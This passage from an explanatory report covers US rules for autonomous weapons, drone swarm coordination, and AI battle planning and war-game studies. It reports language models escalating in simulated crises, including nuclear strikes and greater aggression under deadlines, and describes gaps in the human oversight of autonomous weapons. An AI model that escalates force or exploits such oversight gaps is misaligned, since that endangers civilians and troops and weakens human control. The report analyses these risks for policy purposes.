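| A gun on a crewed ship that shoots down a salvo of missiles while a sailor supervises | No | It defends people on board against a sudden attack |
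| The same gun protecting a deployed ship that has no crew | No | It defends an uncrewed vessel |
| A drone that finds and jams enemy radars by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| A sentry gun that fires at people approaching a base while a soldier supervises | Yes | People are not equipment |
| An uncrewed jet that chooses and attacks intruders in a patrol area | Yes | This goes beyond local defence |

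The directive's word for equipment, "materiel", normally includes aircraft and boats with people inside, so an exempt weapon can still kill. The same machine can also be exempt for one task but not for another. If a pilot supervised the uncrewed jet in the last row while it shot down missiles aimed at a crewed fighter beside it, the jet would probably be exempt for that task.

A more serious difficulty is that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, but exempts semi-autonomous weapons based on how their owners intend to use them. A drone that can choose its own targets may therefore avoid senior review if the service intends an operator to select every target. The US Air Force's new uncrewed jets would be exempt on this ground if, as the service has said, a person decides every weapon release and the jets have no mode intended for anything else. The directive forbids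 commanders to use an exempt weapon autonomously without going back for approval, but in a war, switching to autonomous use might only require changing a setting on a screen.

The service that wants the weapon also first judges whether it needs a review. A working group from the policy, legal, testing, AI and other offices can advise on this, but only when a service or agency asks. Purchasing rules are supposed to make programmes record their reasons for claiming an exemption, and an approver should ask to see that record.

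### Waivers for urgent military need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Only the officials who would have reviewed the weapon can request a waiver: the under secretaries for policy, acquisition and research, and the Vice Chairman.

The waiver covers the senior approvals and the checks that go with them, but on a plain reading it doesn't cover the separate duties to test the weapon and have lawyers review it. The directive doesn't define "urgent" or set an end date, so a waiver granted for one battle could outlast it. A good waiver would name the operation, the number of weapons and an end date.

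### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

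In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. People can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without approving each shot. For example, a commander might send a munition to search a stretch of sea for two hours and attack any warship that matches a stored description. This is a considered decision if the commander knows that no other ships will be there and how often the munition makes mistakes, but it is closer to a gamble if the commander knows neither.

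This flexibility has a good reason behind it. A sailor can't approve shots one by one against forty incoming missiles, and nobody would want that rule on a ship under attack. But it also means that officials could stop keeping a person in the loop for critical decisions, as the Pentagon says it does now, without breaking the directive. (AI companies sometimes set tighter limits on the use of their own models.)

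### How often officials have used the review

Nobody outside the government can say with confidence how often these officials have approved or rejected a weapon. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and about the weapons concerned, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials haven't publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

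This silence could mean that few weapons have ever needed a review, because the exemptions are wide, or that officials have approved several in secret. Publishing the number of requests, approvals, refusals and exemptions would settle much of this without revealing any weapon's design. It would also show whether the review has ever stopped a weapon, which is hard to assume when no refusal has been published.

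### The order to rewrite the directive

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders a revision of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. It also directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements.

As of early December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive. It may have missed the deadline or finished a text that it hasn't released. For now, the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

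Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected to the timetable in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. He asked whether anyone had properly analysed how changes might increase the risks to American troops. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on friendly forces or on civilians in countries that host US bases. Those countries might then close the bases or their airspace, which gives an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

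Gallego's point about the enemy is his best, because it shows that a safety failure can also be a military one. If a painted pattern or false radio signal can make a drone attack an ally's convoy, an adversary could gain more from that than from shooting the drone down. Gallego also asked about recommendations from software that helps people choose targets, and about staff for limiting civilian harm in the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group. But he wrote before there was a new text, so he could argue against haste but couldn't show that the revision would weaken anything. A careful update could fix faults in the directive, such as its unclear treatment of software that selects targets for other weapons.

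### The revised targeting doctrine

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, but the latest public edition dates from 2018, so the main source for the revision is Bloomberg's account, which NDTV carried. The new chapter on the future envisions AI that initiates actions, and suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". According to Bloomberg's account, AI would shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it.

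The chapter also warns that relying on AI alone poses "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. The Joint Staff said the whole revision took several years and described the new material on reducing civilian harm as another important change.

Doctrine guides how commanders and their staffs work, but it can't be used to approve a weapon. A fully autonomous weapon would still have to go through the approval process in Directive 3000.09. The new chapter is better evidence of what commanders may ask for in a few years than of what they can do now.

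### The counter-drone memo and the case for speed

Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September changes the approval process for weapons that bring down drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes his justification: "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions." Unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over US bases, sometimes reportedly in coordinated groups, and Hegseth calls small uncrewed systems "the defining threat of our time".

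Hegseth's case is strongest where the delay has little to do with safety. A base may own a working jammer but wait months for radio clearance or permission to connect it to a network, even if another service has already tested the same device in the same configuration. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists five principles from the memo that took effect immediately, including that buying or delivering a system doesn't count as success until operators can use it lawfully and safely.

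Several changes follow from that argument:

- Legal reviews should normally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need, and systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, skip extensive review.
- Services can't repeat a safety review unless an important change creates a new risk.
- Officials are to grant interim or conditional approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable.
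- Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.
- If an official doesn't act within 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's office.

*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial as an operational "risk of inaction". The corrected version also sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, instead of a deputy general counsel. The Pentagon didn't immediately explain why. Because the task force is responsible for removing delays, its adviser will need enough independence to send back a poor review.

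Treating delay as a risk is sound, and a small calculation shows how it should work. Suppose a base abroad suffers a damaging drone attack once every 200 days on average, and a new system would stop half of them. Waiting 30 days for a review then costs

(30/200) × 0.5 = 0.075 damaging attacks

If the review has a 10 per cent chance of finding and fixing a fault that would otherwise have a 20 per cent chance of bringing down a friendly aircraft, it prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 such losses. The review is then worth the wait only if losing a friendly aircraft is at least 3.75 times as bad as a drone attack. That is the case if the aircraft would be a crowded helicopter and the drones have been hitting parked lorries, but it may not be if they have been hitting barracks. At a base that expects one damaging attack in ten years, waiting lets through an average of only about 0.004 attacks,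 so the review is worth it even if the friendly loss is only about a fifth as bad as an attack.

The memo asks commanders to weigh the risk of using a system against the risk of waiting. But approving is easier than refusing, because an official who refuses must write a signed explanation and one who approves apparently need not. A better rule would require the same short estimate of both risks for either decision. The 10-day limit has a similar weakness. Ten days may be enough to review a familiar jammer but not learned software that picks targets, and a lawyer's main protection is to say that the information is incomplete, so the 10 days haven't started.

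Many of the counter-drone systems covered by the memo attack only equipment, defend a base with people on it and have an operator watching, so Directive 3000.09 exempts them from senior review even if they choose their own targets. For these systems, the safety and legal reviews that Hegseth wants to speed up are the main checks before use. However, the memo leaves the rules for operational use unchanged and authorises no compromise on public safety, according to the Pentagon release reposted by the St Kitts Nevis Observer.

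### What Congress gets to see

Congress has made the Pentagon report more about its decisions under Directive 3000.09, though it can't veto a weapon under the directive. The Congressional Research Service describes three duties from recent annual defence laws. The defence secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The secretary must also send them a comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons every year until the end of 2029. The law for fiscal year 2026 added a requirement that the Pentagon notify Congress of any waiver.

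The committees may therefore know how often officials have used the senior review even though the public doesn't. They may also learn of a revised directive before anyone else. But a notice doesn't suspend a waiver, and members who object would have to hold a hearing, change the law or cut funding, all of which take longer than an urgent deployment. The waiver notices leave out weapons that a service has classed as exempt, so an incorrect exemption could go unnoticed unless the annual report covers it.

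### The 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into law. Its version of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, would require systems to allow human supervision, let people intervene or stop an engagement, and include a fail-safe for manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses would let the services learn from one another's accidents.

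Legislation would make the review harder to abandon, because an administration can rewrite a directive by itself, as NSPM-11 shows, but needs Congress to repeal a law. The bill would also forbid using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It wouldn't ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

The committee's text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its aim isn't to slow these weapons down. Republicans accepted language that came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The text relies on the operational test office to check that weapons work against realistic enemies, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Another provision would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according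 to National Law Review. The test office's independence would matter even more if that command judged the tests of weapons it wanted.

The strictness of the supervision rule would depend on wording that lawyers could dispute. A drone that "allows" supervision while its data link works may lose that link over the battlefield. The rule would change little if it required only that the weapon have the necessary equipment, but if an operator had to be able to intervene throughout the mission, it would rule out many of the weapons that forces want for places where the enemy jams their signals.

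The provisions aren't law yet. The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 17 November, the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common text. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expects the bill and the spending legislation to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). No final text appears to have emerged by early December.

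The autonomous weapons provisions might survive even if this Congress runs out of time to pass them. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and take control in January. Reed, who helped write the Senate language, is in line to chair the committee that approved it (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026).

### The GAO survey of ten AI projects

On 14 October, GAO published a review of how Pentagon teams follow the department's own guidelines for responsible AI. It surveyed one official from each of 10 projects, which included software for identifying targets, processing surveillance and helping with tactical decisions. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main figures:

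- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use.
- Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

The figure on monitoring is the most worrying. The 2021 guidelines are a memo, and GAO's Alissa Czyz stressed that they aren't binding instructions. But for an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, Directive 3000.09 makes monitoring a condition of fielding. The figure shows that people close to a project may not know about a protection that an approver would be counting on. It doesn't prove that anyone broke the directive, because some of the three projects may not be weapons and some of the ten were at an early stage.

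Six officials reported risks and four reported none. The four aren't necessarily running safer projects, because a team that looks carefully will find some risks. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines.

Ten projects is also a very small sample. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, finding misaligned requirements in four of them would be consistent with a rate of anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent across all projects. The survey is good evidence that the problem exists, but it gives little indication of how common it is.

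The division that helps teams apply the guidelines had permission to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. With more than 300 projects, each of the three would have over 100 to advise. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and clarify its oversight body's responsibilities.

### Weapons reviews under international law

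Many other countries are legally required to conduct a review much like the American one. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia and China. The United States hasn't, and conducts its legal reviews under its own policy.

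Article 36 doesn't specify a review method, provide for inspectors or require governments to publish their findings, so a state can say that it reviewed a weapon without showing how. The article also lets states decide when a modified weapon counts as new. For a weapon that learns, a state could treat each retrained version as new or treat ten years of retraining as maintenance, and outsiders might never know which it had chosen.

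### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed specific rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Before this year's review conference, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether the rules would be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

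The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November, after negotiators worked through the night. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Russia's procedural objections had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

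The members compromised by giving the expert group two years to develop an "instrument", the diplomats' word for a text of any legal status, and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots said the mandate sets no clear route to a binding agreement, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

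As Nakamitsu says, the group's task has changed, because it now has to write a text and not only discuss one. But the group still decides by consensus, so the states that refused a binding treaty in November can refuse one again in 2028.

### Where the main parties disagree

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people or have effects nobody can predict, and to restrict all others. The treaty would ban the sentry gun from the table of exemptions, which fires at people approaching a base, even though a soldier supervises it. Stop Killer Robots takes much the same view, and many of the states that seek a treaty favour a similar division between banned and restricted weapons.

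The United States could approve the gun after a senior review. It doesn't support a ban, and in 2018 it argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less danger to civilians. That is plausible when software guides a missile to the correct building. It's much less certain when software chooses which building or person to strike, and accurate guidance is little evidence that software will choose targets accurately. Instead of a ban, the US government has preferred a voluntary declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

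Russia has long argued that existing law is enough. On this view, an autonomous weapon is lawful if its users can tell soldiers from civilians and obey the rules of war. Nearly everyone at the UN talks in Geneva accepts that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but that law doesn't specify how much a commander must know about a weapon's likely behavior before using it.

China has supported a ban in principle, but only on a narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it described "unacceptable" weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways beyond what people expect. The sentry gun wouldn't meet this description because the soldier can switch it off. Neither would almost any weapon a competent army would buy, since commanders want to be able to stop their weapons. Reports from Geneva listed the United States,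 Russia and Israel as opponents of the treaty plan and didn't mention China, but that doesn't mean China supported it.

Ukraine, which uses drones on an enormous scale, was among the states that backed or would accept new rules, according to LB.ua. Its position is some evidence that countries that need these weapons may also want to regulate them.

The supporters could also leave the consensus forum and negotiate in the UN General Assembly or at a separate conference, neither of which would have to give each state a veto. In October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. Governments similarly negotiated a ban on landmines outside the convention in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way would probably begin without them too.

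## Giving one system many vehicles to direct

When officials approve an armed drone, they decide what that drone may do, but their approval settles much less about software that chooses where to send each of fifty such drones. That software might never steer a vehicle or fire a weapon itself, but a mistake in it can affect every vehicle it directs.

### From one order to many routes

Suppose a commander orders two drones to photograph a bridge and a harbour. The software splits the order into tasks that one drone can do and estimates how long each drone would take to reach each place. Drone A is 2 minutes from the bridge and 3 from the harbour, while drone B is 3 minutes from the bridge and 9 from the harbour. Sending the nearer drone, A, to the bridge leaves B with the harbour, for a total of 11 minutes' flying, whereas sending A to the harbour and B to the bridge takes 6 minutes in total.

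In general, if c_ij is the cost of giving task j to vehicle i, the software looks for the assignment with the lowest total

Σ c_ij x_ij

where x_ij is 1 if vehicle i gets task j and 0 if it doesn't. Ten vehicles can share ten tasks in 3,628,800 ways, but standard methods find the best one almost instantly. The problem gets much harder when each vehicle has several tasks to do in sequence, so planners usually settle for a good answer. An approver should ask what the cost includes. If it counts only flying time, the software will send a drone low over a school to save ten seconds.

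The software then plans the routes. Two routes can cross safely if the vehicles reach the crossing at different times, so the software predicts the distance between vehicles at each moment and delays or diverts one if two would come too close. Four vehicles form 6 pairs to check, but 1,000 form 499,500, so in large groups the software normally checks each vehicle only against its neighbours.

If a drone stops responding, the software gives its task to another drone, which may have to drop the task it already had. Someone should decide beforehand how many lost drones will end the mission, because software without such a limit will keep spreading the remaining drones more thinly.

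### Central direction, auctions and broken links

A central planner does all this on one computer. Its operators can read the whole plan in one place, which makes mistakes easier to find, but every vehicle depends on a link to that computer.

Vehicles can also divide the work among themselves, often by auction. Drone B would save 6 minutes by getting the bridge instead of the harbour, while drone A would save only 1. As the bids for the bridge rise, A drops out first and takes the harbour. The two drones reach the 6-minute plan by exchanging bids, without a central computer.

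Jamming affects the two designs differently. A centrally directed drone that loses its link can finish its last order or follow a stored rule, such as returning home, but it gets no new plan. Drones that coordinate among themselves can keep adapting as long as neighbouring drones can still communicate.

Jamming may also cut such a group in two, and neither half can tell whether the other has crashed or only gone silent. If both halves take over all the tasks, the bridge gets photographed twice, which hardly matters. But if the order allowed five attacks and each half counts only its own, the group could make ten. Designers can prevent this by giving each drone its own share of the attacks before take-off and never letting the others use that share if the drone goes silent. The drawback is that the group loses the share of any drone that really has crashed.

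### Swarm trials and combat use

In October 2016, three US Navy F/A-18s released 103 small Perdix drones over California, and the drones flew in formation and adjusted as a group. In 2021, in the last field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, one person using Raytheon's software directed 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. Tests continue, including a live demonstration by airmen in Kansas in May 2026 that appears in Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026). Public reports usually give the number of drones in the air, but the share of tasks completed and the number of collisions would be more useful to someone deciding whether to approve a system.

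In 2022, researchers at Zhejiang University described one of the best-documented Chinese experiments, a civil project in which ten palm-sized drones flew through a bamboo forest using only their own cameras and computers. Each drone broadcast its planned path so that the others could avoid it. This is good evidence that small groups can coordinate in clutter without satellite navigation, although the experiment did not include radio jamming.

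Chinese claims about military drones are much larger and harder to check. The makers of a system called Atlas say one truck can launch 48 drones and one command vehicle can direct 96. In January 2026, state television showed a system that it said could let one soldier control more than 200. Neither claim came with independent figures for losses or performance under jamming.

Ukraine has used coordinated drones in combat, but in much smaller groups than in the big demonstrations. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that one unit had used software from a Ukrainian company, Swarmer, more than 100 times. A typical mission used three drones, one for reconnaissance and two to drop bombs, although Swarmer had tested up to 25 together. People set the area and authorised the strike, and the drones determined when each would attack. The unit needed three people instead of nine.

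### Language models that direct drones

Some developers want commanders to direct a group in ordinary language. In a research system called SwarmGPT, a language model choreographs drones to music, and a separate motion planner changes any path that would cause a collision. Its developers flew as many as 20 real drones with it. This arrangement resembles run-time assurance because the planner can keep the drones apart whatever paths the model generates, but the planner can't check whether those paths lead to the right place.

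An American company, Scout AI, has tried something similar with explosives. *Wired* described a demonstration in February 2026 in which a large language model received a written order to destroy a blue truck. It passed instructions to smaller models on a ground vehicle and two drones, and one of the drones found the truck and blew it up. Destroying one truck on a test range is weak evidence of what the system would do on a road with several blue trucks.

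The Pentagon opened a $100 million contest that winter for software that turns spoken orders into instructions for drone swarms. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's technology would only translate speech into instructions and would not control the drones. That limit still leaves a risk, because translating an order can change what the drones do. "Cover the ridge", for example, can mean watch it or fire at it. Developers could have the software restate each order as a list of places, numbers of vehicles and permitted actions, and wait for a person to confirm the list before any vehicle moves.

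### When advice becomes control

Two of the Pentagon's AI projects show the difference between moving vehicles and advising a commander. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes Swarm Forge as a competition to find tactics for fighting with and against drone swarms. The other project, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the department's chief AI office leads the project and works with several regional commands.

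Advisory software has no direct effect until a person accepts its advice, so its control depends partly on how long that person has to decide. The best public evidence on this comes from the US Air Force's DASH experiments.

In the second experiment, in 2025, human staff and AI tools planned strikes on a given set of targets. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, and the tools produced ten in about 8 seconds, roughly 400 times the rate. But Major General Robert Claude said some of the AI's plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people. The human plans also had errors,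 so both accounts can be right.

Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent 10 seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for a single problem. In practice the officer would read only the few that the software ranked highest, so the ranking would largely determine the decision.

Suppose a target will move in 3 minutes and a plan takes 5 minutes to check. The officer can accept the plan unchecked or let the target go. If commanders punish missed targets more than bad plans, officers will accept nearly every plan, and the force's error rate will become the software's. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that AI is cutting the time military decisions take from days to minutes. Commanders could spend some of the saved time checking plans rather than acting sooner.

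In the third experiment, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, the best AI tool seemed to do far better than people. Its plans were viable and tactically valid 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for human planners, who took about 19 minutes (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). Six companies and an Air Force team supplied tools, so these figures compare the best of several tools with typical human results.

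Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave more reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the human planners under stress and gave them work outside their normal training, and one planner had only two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of new material. The company with the best tool prepared all of it for the software by adjusting spreadsheets and translating text, and the 19-minute comparison does not seem to count that work. None of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and they performed only one of the 13 steps needed to produce a plan that a force could carry out.

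The third experiment also did little to test how the AI handled weather, which had caused it problems in the second. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that the developers had fixed the problem.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China reported an even faster system. They said it used the language model DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters reported the claim in October 2025 but could not verify it. Even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't show whether the assessments were any good.

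INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* recommends stating how the limits on each autonomous function will work in practice. For an advisory tool, the limits should include a minimum review time, and permission to act should lapse if the officer doesn't get that time.

### Losing one aircraft or a thousand

Suppose 1,000 aircraft fly a mission and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the fleet loses one aircraft per mission on average, and the chance of losing at least one is

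1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

Now suppose all the risk comes from one fault in software that every aircraft runs. On 999 missions in 1,000 no aircraft fails, and on the other they all do. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average losses per mission | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of losing at least one | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of losing ten or more | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
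| Chance of losing all 1,000 | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

A tester who watches a single aircraft can't tell the two cases apart, because the aircraft's chance of failing is 0.1 per cent in both. The fleet with the shared fault will also look much safer most of the time.

Real fleets fall in between. If a tenth of each aircraft's risk is shared, the fleet will still lose about one aircraft per mission, and it will lose everything on 1 mission in 10,000. Over 500 missions, the chance of total loss is about 5 per cent.

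In February 2007, a group of F-22s flying from Hawaii to Japan all lost navigation and other systems when they crossed the International Date Line, because of a fault they shared. No number of flights over California would have revealed it. The pilots followed their tankers back to Hawaii, but an uncrewed fleet would have had no pilots to do this.

Flying more aircraft together doesn't help much to find faults they all share. If 1,000 aircraft fly 100 missions together without a failure, the fleet has made 100,000 flights but has met only 100 sets of conditions that could trigger a shared fault. By the usual 3/n rule, the upper limit is about 0.003 per cent per flight for independent failures, but about 3 per cent per mission for fleet-wide failures.

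Using different software in different aircraft reduces the risk of losing the whole fleet. If two versions have independent faults and each runs half the fleet, the chance of losing all 1,000 aircraft falls to 1 in a million, though the chance of losing half rises to about 1 in 500. Real versions are less independent. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers or teams write the same program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than independence would predict, probably because people find the same parts of a problem hard.

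### What approving one vehicle leaves out

Tests of a single vehicle also can't reveal failures that happen only in a group, such as drones colliding with each other, attacking a target that another has already destroyed, or overloading a radio channel that 200 of them share. Mistakes can also do more harm in a group. A mistaken attack by one drone hits one place, but an error in a shared target list could send a hundred drones to the wrong places before anybody sees the first result.

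A grant of control for a fleet therefore needs entries that a grant for one vehicle doesn't:

- the largest number of vehicles in the air at once, and how many may run the same software version;
- the total number of attacks the group may make, and how it divides that number if its links fail;
- which vehicles receive an update first, and how many missions they must fly before the rest get it;
- which shared services, such as satellite navigation or a target list, every vehicle relies on.

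Approvers could raise the number of vehicles in stages, say from 4 to 12 to 40, with new group tests each time. An update that goes to 40 aircraft first can destroy at most 40 if the fault is in the update and doesn't spread through shared data. (How many vehicles one person can supervise sets a separate limit.)

### Whether rival systems could escalate too fast to stop

The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon’s Bet on Autonomous Warfare* reports that some states fear taking people out of the loop would make war more likely and cause unpredictable escalation. These states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, but the United States declined to support it, citing the need to stay ahead of China and Russia.

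Two rival systems patrolling the same border could escalate rapidly if each answered every 10 enemy aircraft with 12 of its own. Each reply would multiply the numbers by 1.2, so 10 aircraft would become more than 100 after 13 replies. At 10 seconds per reply, that would take just over two minutes. If each side answered 10 aircraft with 9, the numbers would shrink, however fast the computers were. When the response rule does cause escalation, the speed of the replies determines whether a person has time to step in.

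Physical limits help, since neither side can send aircraft it doesn't have ready. But software can change weapons settings or radar modes much faster than aircraft can take off.

Financial markets offer a partial precedent. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. Prices began to recover just after an automatic five-second pause in one major futures market. Nobody can halt two hostile air forces the way an exchange can halt all its traders. There seems to be no documented case of armed autonomous systems escalating against each other in this way, so the claim rests on reasoning about the mechanism and on analogies.

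Researchers have looked for more direct evidence in war games played by language models. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five models. In each game, eight copies of the same model ran eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from actions that included negotiation and nuclear attack. All five models escalated in some games, often in ways that were hard to predict, and a few games ended in nuclear strikes. GPT-4-Base, which had not had the usual safety training, was the most violent.

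That study had no human players, but Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models often agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and responded strongly to changes in the scenario.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a successor study using newer models in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of them. None of the models surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

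These results are a good reason not to assume that a language model will be cautious in a crisis, but they are a poor guide to how often one would escalate in reality. The researchers wrote the scenarios and the lists of options, and a model may treat the exercise as fiction, in which crises tend to get worse. Newer models have also replaced all three that Payne tested. GPT-5.2's reaction to deadlines is probably the most useful finding, because it means a model that passes a test with no deadline could behave differently when its operators are in a hurry.

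An approver can set a sensible limit without settling the whole argument. Software could have standing permission to hold its position or withdraw, but need a person's approval for any move to a higher level of force. This would cause some delay, which could be too long against incoming missiles, so purely defensive fire would need its own rule.

### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

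On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities" and to combine buying drones with using them. Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead the project. West has since taken leave from the unit. They work through a Pentagon office. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* gives that office sole responsibility for integrating all the department's uncrewed and autonomous programmes.

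West and Strasiser's memorandum of 30 November, which set the deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, also set three earlier dates, as Vincent reports:

- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics.
- 31 December 2026: confer with Congress on the command's powers.
- 7 January 2027: nominate a commander.

None of these milestones depends on a test result.

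The memo adds that if Congress doesn't legislate, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". It's unclear how far that would go. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by law, but National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law and must notify Congress within 60 days. If National Law Review is right, the command could open on time without the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants.

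In a letter written on 19 October, West and Strasiser promised that "evidence will decide outcomes". According to MeriTalk, they said competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity and which it drops, and that nobody would declare a system ready "on paper". This is better than relying on sales material, but a week-long competition is unlikely to reveal a fault that occurs once in 1,000 missions, and combat provides evidence only after someone has approved the weapon. They also didn't specify in the letter when operational testing would start. National Law Review expects a joint task force for autonomous warfare to handle that testing along with training and deployment, so the body judging the evidence would also be under pressure to field the drones.

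Congress may not fund the plan. The Pentagon requested $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which Hegseth said would help launch the command, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*. Nearly all the group's new money depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority (Inside Government Contracts, *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare*, 2026). In October, Myers's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (2026) reported that the bill's passage was in doubt.

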